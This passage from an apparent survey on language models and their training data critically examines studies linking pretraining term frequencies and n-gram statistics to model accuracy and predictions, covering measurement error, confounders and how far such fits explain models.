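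Labelling 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of the text used for OLMo 2, took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. At the same rate, labelling all the text would take about fifteen years. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learned facts better when the text named the people or things explicitly, so counting "the team" as equal to "Buffalo Bills" may overstate what the model could learn from it.

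**Tokenisation.** A byte search for the showman "Buffalo Bill" also counts every mention of the Buffalo Bills. A token search excludes them if the tokenizer treats "Bills" as one token, but includes them if it splits the word into "Bill" and "s". Rates per million tokens are comparable only when the tokenizer is the same, because the total number of tokens also depends on it. The Pile has 286 billion tokens when split at word boundaries, 334 billion with Pythia's tokenizer and 383 billion with Llama 2's.

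**Duplicates.** If the model trained on both copies of document 1, both belong in a count of exposures. A researcher who wants to know in how many different contexts the fact occurs should count the two copies once. Removing exact copies is not always enough to get an accurate count of contexts. C4 has no exact copies, but it contains large groups of pages generated from one template, such as pages on a telephone lookup site that differ only in the phone number.

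Raw counts give enormous weight to a few very common items. In the BERT study described earlier, Paris appeared about ten times as often with France as with Germany. Those two raw counts differ by 28,493, while the counts for a pair seen 10 times and a pair seen once differ by 9. In base-10 logarithms both gaps are about 1, which is more plausible if each tenfold increase in exposure has a similar effect. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add a small constant to the counts first, and the choice of constant matters for rare items. Adding 1 puts counts of 0 and 1 about 0.3 apart on the log scale, and adding 0.01 puts them about 2 apart. Rank correlations avoid the problem because they use only the order of the counts.

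### How errors in a count weaken a correlation

Suppose a researcher picks one of these methods and finds only a weak correlation between the count and a model's accuracy. It could be weak because frequency matters little, or because the count is a poor measure of what the model saw. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the count × reliability of the behaviour measure)

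Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between items, with the rest due to error. It runs from 0 to 1. If the log counts in a substitute corpus correlate at 0.8 with those in the real training text, and the errors are random, the reliability of the substitute is 0.8², or 0.64. The measure of behaviour has errors as well, for instance because a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another. Suppose its reliability is 0.75, and that the true correlation is 0.5. The researcher should then expect to observe

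0.5 × √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.35

With 30 facts, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The researcher could easily report that frequency has no effect even when the true correlation is moderately strong. Dividing the observed correlation by the square-root term gives an estimate of the true one, but its accuracy depends on the reliability estimates, and it can exceed 1 if they are too low.

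The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true counts, to the behaviour and to each other. Missed aliases can violate this assumption. If people with many nicknames are both undercounted and harder for the model to recognise, the error will strengthen the correlation instead of weakening it.

Attenuation can also distort comparisons between rival explanations. Suppose two statistics both have a true correlation of 0.5 with the behaviour, but one has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. With the same behaviour measure, their expected correlations are 0.41 and 0.31. The first looks like the better explanation only because its counts are more reliable. Statistics based on long n-grams or rare names are especially likely to be underrated in this way, since many of their counts are close to zero and a few missed matches can change them a lot.

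## Relating frequency to what a model gets right

Researchers who use corpus statistics mostly test whether a model is more accurate on numbers, names and tasks that are common in its training text, and they usually find that it is. This result is harder to interpret, because common items also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Multiplication is a useful test because the right answer doesn't depend on how often anyone has written the numbers down. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, and two smaller relatives. They multiplied each first number below 100 by second numbers up to 50, put up to 16 solved examples in the prompt, and counted how often each first number occurs in the Pile. GPT-J's accuracy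 differed by more than 20% between 23 and 24, although a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with either. They summarised the results with a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of items − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

The table shows some of GPT-J's results. For the unit conversions, the frequency is how many times the number and the unit occur within five words of each other.

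| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5 | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100 | 0 |

The gap for multiplication is very large, but each group contains only about ten first numbers. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply. A student who understood multiplication but made occasional slips would do better with 2, 10 and 20 than with 67 or 83. The comparison of 23 with 24 is more convincing because the numbers are close in size, but 24 has more divisors and appears in more multiplication problems. Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim and that confounders may remain.

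They suggest that the gap disappears for converting decades to years because the model has learned the rule, to add a zero. That may be right, but at 100% accuracy the gap has to be zero however the model gets its answers. With two solved examples instead of sixteen, the same task had a gap of 38.8 points. Frequency effects are visible only where a model makes mistakes. A current model that multiplied two-digit numbers perfectly would show no gap either, and we couldn't tell from this test whether it had learned a rule or memorized the whole multiplication table.

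### Questions and the documents that could answer them

Frequency should matter for facts for a more obvious reason, because a model can't work out where Dante was born the way it can work out 23 × 18. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a program that recognises aliases to count the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. On a set of trivia questions, BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

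The count is rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count still tracked accuracy better than simpler counts did. The number of documents that mention the subject alone, or the answer alone, also correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two names co-occurred fewer than five times. So the fame of Dante or Florence doesn't seem to be enough by itself for a model to answer correctly, although models get so few of these questions right that a weak effect would be hard to see.

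The counts for the trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across four large corpora, including C4 and the Pile. A researcher who substituted one of these corpora for another would therefore have ranked the questions in nearly the same order.

Kandpal and colleagues considered whether questions with few relevant documents are simply harder. People did best on those questions, while the models did worst. However, the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the researchers suggest that shorter articles on obscure subjects made the task easier. The comparison shows that the rare questions were not badly worded or confusing, but it gives little evidence about whether the facts are equally easy for a model to learn.

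They then chose 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every document in C4 that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, it did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents and only slightly worse on those that had few.

This is good evidence that the deleted documents mattered. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, so a model trained on C4 with a random 30% removed would have been a fairer baseline. More importantly, the experiment reduced every question's document count to zero. If the retrained model did about equally badly on all the questions, the size of the drop would mostly reflect the original correlation between counts and accuracy, including any confounders.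 Testing whether a model learns a fact better from 10,000 documents than from 10 would require varying the number of documents for the same fact.

### What else changes with frequency

At least four other things tend to change along with the number of exposures:

- **Ease.** Common numbers are often small or round. Questions about famous people often ask for simple facts.
- **Variety of phrasing.** A fact in 1,000 documents has usually appeared in many different sentences. A model might need that variety, and 1,000 copies of one sentence might teach it much less.
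- **Fame.** Text about a famous person covers their work, family and country as well as the fact in question, and these give a model other routes to the answer.
- **Regularity.** Some answers follow a pattern. A model can guess that the University of Warsaw is in Warsaw without having seen the fact. If regular items are more common than irregular ones, accuracy will rise with frequency for that reason too. It can also go the other way, since the most common English verbs are often irregular.

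A correlation between counts and accuracy adds all of these together. Suppose that accuracy depends on exposures and on ease, and that both effects are straight lines on a logarithmic scale of frequency. Then

observed slope = effect of exposures + (effect of ease × increase in ease with frequency)

BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points over a thousandfold increase in relevant documents, or 10 points for each tenfold increase. Repeated exposure could account for all 10 points, or for only 4, with the other 6 coming from easier questions. Both explanations predict the same graph, and adding more questions of the same kind would only make the 10-point estimate more precise. Researchers can adjust for a confounder if they have measured it, but variety and ease are much harder to measure than document counts.

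### How pooled data can mislead

A similar problem arises when researchers pool different kinds of items. The table shows invented results for 200 questions, half with many relevant documents and half with few.

| Kind of question | Few documents | Many documents |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 16 of 20 right (80%) | 64 of 80 right (80%) |
| Scholars' birth years | 16 of 80 right (20%) | 4 of 20 right (20%) |
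| All questions | 32 of 100 right (32%) | 68 of 100 right (68%) |

In the pooled data, accuracy more than doubles as the number of documents increases, but within each kind of question, frequency makes no difference. The pooled effect arises entirely because questions about capitals are both easier and better documented. Pooling can also hide a real effect, for instance if the better-documented kind of question is the harder one.

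Accuracy can differ greatly between subjects. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) tested GPT-4 on facts about popular, middling and obscure entities, and accuracy fell from each group to the next. But for the most popular entities, accuracy was 48% on general questions and only 16% on questions about academics. Anyone interpreting the frequency effect in a data set that mixed the two would first need to split the data by subject.

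A newer study shows the same difficulty with languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B, a fully open model trained mainly on English, on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. They counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer. With all 12 languages combined, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

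There are two reasons to discount that figure, which makes frequency look almost sufficient to predict whether the model gets a fact right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so the probability of being right has to be estimated by averaging over facts with similar counts, which removes most of the scatter. Pooling the languages also strengthens the correlation, because English facts have high counts and OLMo gets about 80% of them right, while counts and accuracy are both lower for most other languages.

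Accuracy rose with frequency within each language, so pooling the languages didn't create the relation. But frequency was much less useful for predicting whether the model would get an individual fact right. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the frequency cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In English, predictions based on this cutoff were correct for 82% of the facts, but predicting a right answer every time would have been correct for about 80%. In Spanish, the best cutoff gave correct predictions for 60%.

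When a question isn't in English, a fact's count in the question's language can also be the wrong statistic. In Arabic, OLMo correctly answered 209 questions whose counts fell below the best threshold of 3,485 documents. The researchers attribute this to the model learning the facts in English and transferring them. As evidence, they show that OLMo's internal representations of the Arabic and English versions of a prompt were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since many involved continents or religions, which have few possible answers. If transfer is the right explanation, the relevant exposures are mostly in English, and a researcher who counted only Arabic text would wrongly conclude that frequency hardly mattered for these facts.

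### When the relation appears in training

A finished model gives only one set of accuracies to compare with the counts. Biderman and colleagues, who developed the Pythia models, repeated the arithmetic and trivia tests at a series of checkpoints, each time counting only the text the model had already processed. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with frequency after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models. In multiplication, the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers widened as training continued.

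Biderman and colleagues describe the correlation as an emergent property of larger models. But the smaller models rarely answered correctly, and a model that fails on everything can't do better on common numbers than on rare ones. The correlation may simply appear once a model is large enough and has trained for long enough to get some answers right. The widening gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers is more informative. A model that was learning a general method of multiplication should eventually do as well on rare numbers as on common ones, and these models hadn't done so by the end of training.

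In OLMo-7B, the correlation between fact frequency and recall was weak after 41 billion tokens and reached 0.95 after 125 billion. Pythia's 65,000 steps amount to about 136 billion tokens. These similar figures don't establish a common threshold, because the models and questions differ and OLMo's fact counts came from the whole corpus instead of the part processed so far. In both models, the relation to frequency developed during training.

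### Word frequencies and whole benchmarks

The studies so far compare items within one corpus. One can also compare corpora and ask whether a model does better on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, when its training text uses the same words. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models of three sizes, up to 3.36 billion parameters, on samples of four corpora. They measured the match between the words of a corpus and those of a benchmark with a unigram cross-entropy:

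UCE = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the benchmark's words, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. A lower value means a better match. If "boil" makes up 1% of a benchmark's words, halving its share of the corpus raises the value by 0.01 bits. Nearly every benchmark word occurred in all four corpora, so the differences came from how often the words occurred.

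On each of ten benchmarks, models did better when they had trained on a corpus that matched the benchmark more closely. On HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense, C4 was a closer match than DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and produced more accurate models, even though researchers generally consider the two newer corpora to be of higher quality.

Kim and colleagues trained sixteen small models on different samples to check that the result was stable, but samples from the same corpus had nearly identical word frequencies. The study therefore effectively compares only four corpora, which also differ in topic, style and filtering. The researchers also checked whether the corpora contained the test questions. For nine of the twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions shared a 13-word sequence with the sampled text, so copying is unlikely to be the main explanation for the results on those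 benchmarks.

The researchers then changed the training text. They kept the 20% of FineWeb-Edu documents whose words best matched seven chosen benchmarks, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from either this selection or a random one. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks was 61.9% with the matched selection, up from 59.1% with the random one. On four other benchmarks it rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the variation between training runs. With DCLM as the source, the gain on the chosen benchmarks was 4.1 points, or 3.4 points when the researchers first removed documents that overlapped with the test questions.

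This rules out differences between whole corpora as an explanation, because the training text for both models came from the same source. But a document that uses the words of a science quiz is probably about science, so the selection changed topics and facts along with word frequencies. Kim and colleagues also tried selecting documents by similarity of meaning. This method matched the benchmarks' words less closely, yet it did at least as well in one of four settings. Word frequencies may therefore be partly a marker of relevant content.

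All of these models chose among given answers by comparing the answers' probabilities. The researchers leave open whether the relation holds after such models are trained further to become assistants. The measure also failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. The failure on arithmetic suggests that the earlier results for common numbers don't extend in any simple way to the general vocabulary of a corpus.

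### Tasks of equal difficulty

A better design is to keep the difficulty the same and vary only the frequency. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression*, testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They argued that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the task is common in its training text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines that answer.

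Decoding a shift cipher by moving each letter back 12 places takes no more work than moving it back 13, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in web text. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the same sentence with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English with a similar opening, as we would expect if the model decoded a few letters and filled in the rest with likely words.

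The researchers found similar differences in other tasks. These are GPT-4's accuracies:

| What the researchers varied | Common or likely version (%) | Rare or unlikely version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of Pig Latin, a word game | 42 | 23 |
| The sentence to recover from a cipher | 51 | 13 |
| The sentence that results from reversing a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| The sentence to put into cipher | 21 | 11 |

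The first row concerns task frequency, and the next two concern the probability of the correct answer. In the last row, the researchers varied the input, which generally mattered less than the output.

Differences in difficulty are a much less plausible explanation for these pairs than for Razeghi and colleagues' numbers. Still, the number of steps is an imperfect measure of difficulty. With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 bring each letter back to where it started. A model that moved the letters in the wrong direction would therefore get the right answer with a shift of 13 but not with a shift of 12. But McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks without this quirk. GPT-4 correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and failed on the same number when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add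 31.

Matching the ciphers' difficulty doesn't separate the amount of text from its variety. Web pages that use the common cipher include coded jokes, explanations, tables and program code. A hundred times more text probably also means many more kinds of text, so we can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-4 needed the quantity or the variety.

These models are now several generations old. Prabhakar and colleagues found a spike at a shift of 13 in 2024, so writing out the steps did not remove the effect in the models of that time. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses a stricter test on two families of small models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. It gives them random strings of letters, with the 26 possible shifts as candidate answers. A random string fits every shift equally well, so any stable preference must come from the model, and difficulty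 can't explain it.

None of these experiments tests the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which developers train to work through long intermediate calculations, so they don't show whether the effect persists in those models. Even if a reasoning model decoded both ciphers perfectly, frequency could still affect how much calculation it needed, so a fair test would compare the length of its calculations as well as its answers. The test would also need messages long enough, or unlikely enough, to produce some errors.

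### An apparent conflict over grammar

Results on grammar seem contradictory. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, distinguish singular from plural nouns. The paper compared pairs such as "The zombie walks" and "The zombie walk", and scored each noun by how strongly a model preferred the correct sentence. It used 500 sampled sentences per noun in each of ten tasks, and the nouns occurred between about 100 and a million times. Frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03.

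Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, found strong effects of frequency on nearly the same grammatical rule, but they counted verbs. They gave BERT sentences with the verb missing and compared the probabilities it gave the verb's two forms, such as "add" and "adds". In artificial sentences made from random nouns and verbs, BERT chose the wrong form 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one.

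Common forms also tend to be more common than their alternatives, so these figures can't separate the effect of a form's own count from the effect of the ratio between the two forms. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the training text, put back a chosen number of them, and trained new models. In one series, they kept the two forms equally frequent and raised both counts from 1 to 10,000, and errors fell steadily. In another, they kept the count of the correct form fixed and made the other form more common, and errors rose. Answering the question about Dante would require this kind of experiment, which changes the count while keeping the verb the same.

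Much of the conflict disappears once we look at what each test compares. For any predictor that assigns consistent probabilities, the preference for one verb form over another splits into two parts:

log [P(combats | sentence) / P(combat | sentence)] = log [P(combats) / P(combat)] + log [P(sentence | combats) / P(sentence | combat)]

The first term on the right is the relative frequency of the two forms. The second measures how much better the rest of the sentence fits one form than the other. In BERT's training text, "combat" was 102 times as common as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. The rest of the sentence must therefore favour "combats" by a factor of more than 102 for a predictor to choose it. A strange artificial sentence may not provide evidence that strong.

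The frequency of the noun has no such direct role. "The zombie walks" and "The zombie walk" contain the same noun, so its probability cancels when we compare them. The relative frequency of "walks" and "walk" does matter, but Yu and colleagues drew the verbs for every noun at random from the same list, so a bias towards the more common verb form would have affected all the nouns about equally. The bias would also cancel within a noun's overall score, which averages singular and plural subjects. A bias towards "walk" makes the correct verb less likely to get the higher probability after "the zombie" and more likely to get it after "the zombies", by the same amount.

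Models seem to need few examples to learn whether a noun is singular or plural, which would limit any indirect effect of the noun's frequency. Yu and colleagues taught BERT and GPT-2 invented nouns with five sentences each, and with some kinds of sentence the models did about as well as on real nouns. Wei and colleagues found that BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb form to learn its number. If nouns are similar, models do most of this learning before a noun's 100th occurrence, where Yu and colleagues' range begins, so they would find little of the effect.

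Wei and colleagues also checked whether rare verbs and lopsided pairs cause errors in the same way. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a verb was singular or plural from BERT's representation of it. The classifier often failed on rare verbs, which suggests that BERT had not learned their number. On lopsided pairs the classifier did no worse than usual, but BERT still tended to choose the more common form. More examples of the correct form would therefore help with rare verbs, while errors on lopsided pairs depend on how many examples the competing form has.

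Neither study explains why models do better on some nouns than on others. In Yu and colleagues' results, nouns that scored well in one task or model also tended to score well in others, so something about the nouns or their use in text must matter besides frequency. Kim and colleagues' newer measure has a similar limitation. It failed to rank corpora on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of pairs of sentences that share most of their words and therefore most of their word frequencies.

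## Judging a close fit between corpus statistics and predictions

Accuracy measures only whether a model's answer was right. Researchers can make a more detailed comparison by checking whether corpus statistics reproduce the probabilities that a model gives to every possible next token, including when its top choice is wrong. Nguyen did this with several hundred statistics for a model trained on short children's stories. For 78% of the tokens in new stories, the closest statistic had the same top choice as the model. How strongly this suggests that the model works from such statistics depends largely on how he chose the closest one.

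### Keeping, dropping and marginalising tokens

Each of Nguyen's statistics comes from a rule that turns the last few tokens of the context into a pattern to count. The rule does one of these things with each token:

- It keeps the token, so only text with the same token in that place matches.
- It drops the token, as if the context had never contained it.
- It marginalises the token, so any token in that place matches.

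The options loosely imitate attention, which lets a transformer (the usual type of language model) draw on some earlier tokens and ignore others. Marginalising is meant for tokens that could change without affecting what comes next, such as "tired" in "the tired dog" if replacing it with "furry" would make no difference. The rule's prediction is then the usual n-gram ratio of counts, with the pattern in place of the context.

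The table applies three rules to "the tired dog". The counts are invented, and only three words can come next.

| Rule | Pattern | Count | slept | barked | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every token | the tired dog | 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Drop "tired" | the dog | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Marginalise "tired" | the (any word) dog | 50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The model's own prediction | | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

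To measure how far a rule is from the model, Nguyen uses the variational distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

For the rule that keeps every token, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3. Dropping "tired" gives 0.4 and marginalising it gives 0.2, so marginalising is the best rule for this prediction. Nguyen recalculates all the distances at the next token, where a different rule may be best.

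He also reports top-1 agreement, the share of tokens for which the best rule and the model assign the highest probability to the same next token. The example would count as a disagreement, because the most probable next token is "barked" under the best rule and "slept" under the model.

Nguyen tested a 160-million-parameter model on 100 stories that it had not trained on, about 22,000 tokens in all. These are the results for rules that use up to seven tokens of context:

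| Rules to choose from | Number of rules | Top-1 agreement (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-off | 1 | 56.7 | 0.466 |
| Suffix rules, which keep an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 8 | 65.6 | 0.381 |
| Subgram rules, which keep or drop any token | 128 | 71.1 | 0.335 |
| All rules, including those that marginalise | several hundred | 78.0 | 0.274 |

Back-off is a single fixed procedure. It uses the longest run of latest tokens that occurs in the training text, up to seven.

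Some of the best rules make intuitive sense. After "Roxy loved to" in one of the new stories, the model's top choice was "play". The best rule also favoured "play". It marginalised the name and kept "loved to" and the full stop before the name. The match alone doesn't show that the model ignored the name, even though that is easy to believe.

Agreement was lower on Wikipedia with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but it rose in the same order, from 43.9% for back-off to 65.0% for all rules.

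### Why more rules give a closer match

Back-off always uses one of the eight suffix rules, so the first two rows of the table differ only in how Nguyen chose the rule. Back-off chooses the rule based on the context, without using the model's prediction. For the second row, he picked whichever suffix rule came closest to the prediction. The gain of 8.9 points therefore comes entirely from choosing the rule after seeing the prediction.

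Hindsight helps more when there are more rules to choose from. The smallest of 128 distances can't be larger than the smallest of any eight of them, so adding rules can bring the best one closer to the model but never push it further away. This would be true even if the added rules had nothing to do with how the model works. If each of the 128 rules predicted a different next token, they could cover most of the plausible continuations in a children's story.

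Nguyen considers a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token a probability of 1. One of these rules would always match the model's top prediction, so the 100% agreement would be meaningless. He argues that his own rules are better because adding more of them also reduces the average distance from the model's predictions. The artificial rules would stay far from the model's predictions whenever those were uncertain. If the model split its probability evenly between two tokens, the nearest artificial rule would be at a distance of 0.5.

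This rules out the extreme case. But the smallest distance can only fall or stay the same when rules are added, so the average could be falling because the added rules are better or just because there are more rules to choose from in hindsight. Some of the improvement is probably real, since it makes sense to ignore a character's name, but the results don't show how much.

The fit also does not show what makes one model better than another. Nguyen trained models of three sizes on the stories, and the largest predicted the actual next token 66.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the smallest. Yet top-1 agreement with the best rule was between 77.9% and 78.2% for all three.

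### What would make the fit explanatory

Nguyen calls his results descriptions because they rely on this hindsight. They show that a prediction often has the simple form of a ratio of counts, but they don't explain how the rule is selected.

A description can still be useful. When Nguyen trained a model for too long, its predictions from short contexts got worse even on the training stories, apparently because it was memorising long passages. He suggests using this decline as a sign to stop training, so that developers wouldn't need to set text aside to decide when to stop.

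Turning the description into an explanation would require a selector, a procedure that chooses the rule from the context alone. Back-off is a crude selector, and a better one could be a small program trained to predict which rule will come closest to the model's prediction. If it reached 75% agreement on new stories, most of the 78% agreement could be achieved without seeing the model's predictions first, and researchers could study the selector to find out when the model ignores a name or relies on a longer phrase. If no selector did much better than back-off, there would be little reason to think that the rules explain how the model chooses its predictions.

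Nguyen's 100 stories were new to the language model, but he chose the rules by looking at the model's predictions for those same stories. A fair test would fit the selector on one set of stories and measure agreement on another.

The 78% also needs a baseline. Nguyen compares it with the model's 69.6% accuracy on the actual next token, but that comparison doesn't account for picking, from several hundred rules, the one that best matches the model's prediction. Repeating the whole procedure with the wrong counts, such as counts from another corpus or counts shuffled among contexts, would be more informative. If the best of several hundred rules built from wrong counts still agreed with the model 60% of the time, only 18 points of the agreement would be due to the right counts.

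Another baseline is a model trained on different text. If the counts matched its predictions just as well, the match would reflect something common to children's stories in general, and would not show that the first model's predictions came from its own training text. Such baselines are less necessary for theories that derive a model's representations from co-occurrence, because these theories produce a prediction before anyone inspects the model.

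### Predictions that are stable across training runs

Nguyen found one way to predict where the rules will fit. He trained the model five times on the same stories in different orders, and measured how much the five predictions differed for each of the 7-token contexts in his study of frequency. When the runs agreed closely, some suffix rule was usually close to all five predictions. He found nearly the same pattern in Wikipedia.

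Unstable predictions can't fit a single rule well. This is a mathematical certainty, because if two runs give predictions that are 0.6 apart, no rule can be closer than 0.3 to both. But it is an empirical finding that when runs agreed, their predictions usually matched one of the rules, since they could have agreed on predictions that matched none.

Models usually agree more about common contexts, but frequency doesn't fully explain the finding. Nguyen found that some fairly common contexts gave unstable predictions and some rare ones gave stable predictions. In many of the stable cases, the counts for the full seven tokens fitted badly, but those for a shorter ending fitted well. Stability can be measured without counts, so it can be used to forecast where counts will fit well. Nguyen suggests treating the unstable predictions as noise.

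However, we can't infer from stability which rule will fit or whether the model uses it. A model that had learned a rule of grammar would also make the same prediction in every run, and n-gram counts would match that prediction, as they do with adjective order. All five runs also used the same stories, so we can't tell from their agreement which features of the text produced it.

### Predicting many models from three statistics

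The study of behavioural phases by Michaelov and colleagues, which tracked three architectures during training, leaves much less room for hindsight. It predicts the probability that a model gives to a word from a weighted sum:

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × log 5-gram probability + b₃ × similarity

Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, using word vectors from a separate program. The researchers estimated the constant and the three weights separately for each model at each checkpoint, from about 78,000 words in natural sentences. Each set of weights applies to every word, whereas Nguyen's method allows a new choice for every token.

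At its best, the formula accounted for between 86% and 98% of the variation in the log probabilities, depending on the model. The fit peaked early in training, when the models relied most heavily on word frequency. It then fell sharply as the weight on frequency fell and the weight on 5-grams rose, before the weights began to settle. After the first few steps of training, the fit never dropped below 50%.

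The 98% figure therefore describes models that have barely begun to learn. The fit fell most in the largest Pythia models, during the period when they began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. So the simple statistics are least successful with the models whose abilities most need explaining. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models had come to rely on more complex cues.

The results pass the test on held-out contexts. When the researchers applied the estimated weights to a further 39,000 words, the fit was almost the same. A search with infini-gram found none of the sentences in any model's training text.

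They also tried mismatched counts, using counts from the Pile for models trained on another corpus, OpenWebText, and vice versa. This hardly changed the fit either. They reasonably take this as a sign that the results are robust, but it also limits what the fit can show. If counts from text a model wasn't trained on predict its behaviour as well as counts from its own training text, the fit is evidence about English in general and gives no specific evidence that the model's own corpus produced its predictions. The two corpora may be too similar for this to be a hard test, and shuffled counts would be a stricter test.

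### What agreement between architectures supports

Michaelov and colleagues tested existing models and also trained six small models of each of three types: a transformer, a recurrent network called RWKV and a state-space model called Mamba. RWKV and Mamba carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention over earlier tokens. Each transformer had a matching RWKV and Mamba model trained on the same text in the same order. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the log probabilities from different models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across types.

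Models without attention went through the phases too, which is good evidence against any explanation of the phases that depends on attention. The cause is more likely to be something all the models shared. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that it may be the task of predicting the next word, which is plausible given how much weight the training penalty puts on whatever is common. But every model in the study learned this task from English text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the text.

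Agreement between architectures doesn't help much in choosing between memory and rules as explanations of what a model eventually learns. We expect early predictions to follow word frequency under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio of the two explanations is close to 1. Two models can also output similar probabilities while computing them in different ways.

The account is incomplete even as a description. The phases came earlier in larger Pythia models but later in the larger of two GPT-2 models, and the researchers don't have a rule that predicts the timing. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, so it is still unclear whether larger models of these types behave like larger transformers.

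### Chomsky's three levels of adequacy

Linguists argued about the value of a close fit long before neural language models existed. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished three levels of success for a theory of language. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The boy who is singing can dance". The corresponding question is "Can the boy who is singing dance?", and nobody says "Is the boy who singing can dance?"

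- A grammar is observationally adequate if it covers the data. It must accept the good question and reject the bad one.
- It is descriptively adequate if it also describes what a native speaker knows. Here it would have to say that speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, "can", to the front, and that they do not simply move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- A theory of language is explanatorily adequate if it accounts for how children acquire that grammar. It must say why they arrive at this rule from the sentences they hear, when a simpler rule would fit most of those sentences.

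Chomsky therefore means something much stronger by "descriptive" than Nguyen does. In a passage that Pietroski quotes in *Vocabulary Matters*, Chomsky writes that large-scale descriptive adequacy "is by no means easy to approach", but that linguists should still pursue "much higher goals".

Chomsky was writing about people, but the levels apply fairly well to language models. An n-gram rule that matches a model's output reaches the observational level at most. A descriptively adequate account would identify what the model has learned, and an explanatory one would show why training on that text led the model to learn that instead of something else that fitted the text equally well.

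### Choosing the best available explanation

Ziv and colleagues argue that science proceeds by inference to the best explanation, in which researchers compare explicit theories and prefer the one that best accounts for the observations. One of their examples is the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died," which English speakers find almost impossible to follow. Perhaps their grammar forbids so much nesting, or perhaps it allows the nesting but their working memory can't keep track of it.

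Memory limits and grammar alone could each explain why people reject the sentence. Under either explanation, we would expect few such sentences in a corpus, so a count couldn't decide between them. But only the memory explanation also accounts for why the difficulty grows with each level of nesting and changes when the innermost noun is a pronoun, which makes it the better explanation.

Ziv and colleagues mainly criticize the use of language models as evidence about human language. Some researchers take the models' success to support a theory in which people learn language with few built-in assumptions about grammar. Ziv and colleagues reply that these researchers haven't specified the theory. Saying that it learns about as well as a language model doesn't make it definite enough to compare with its rivals. The same objection applies to the claim that corpus statistics explain a language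 model. Until someone specifies which statistic applies in which context, nobody can compare that claim with the claim that the model learned a rule.

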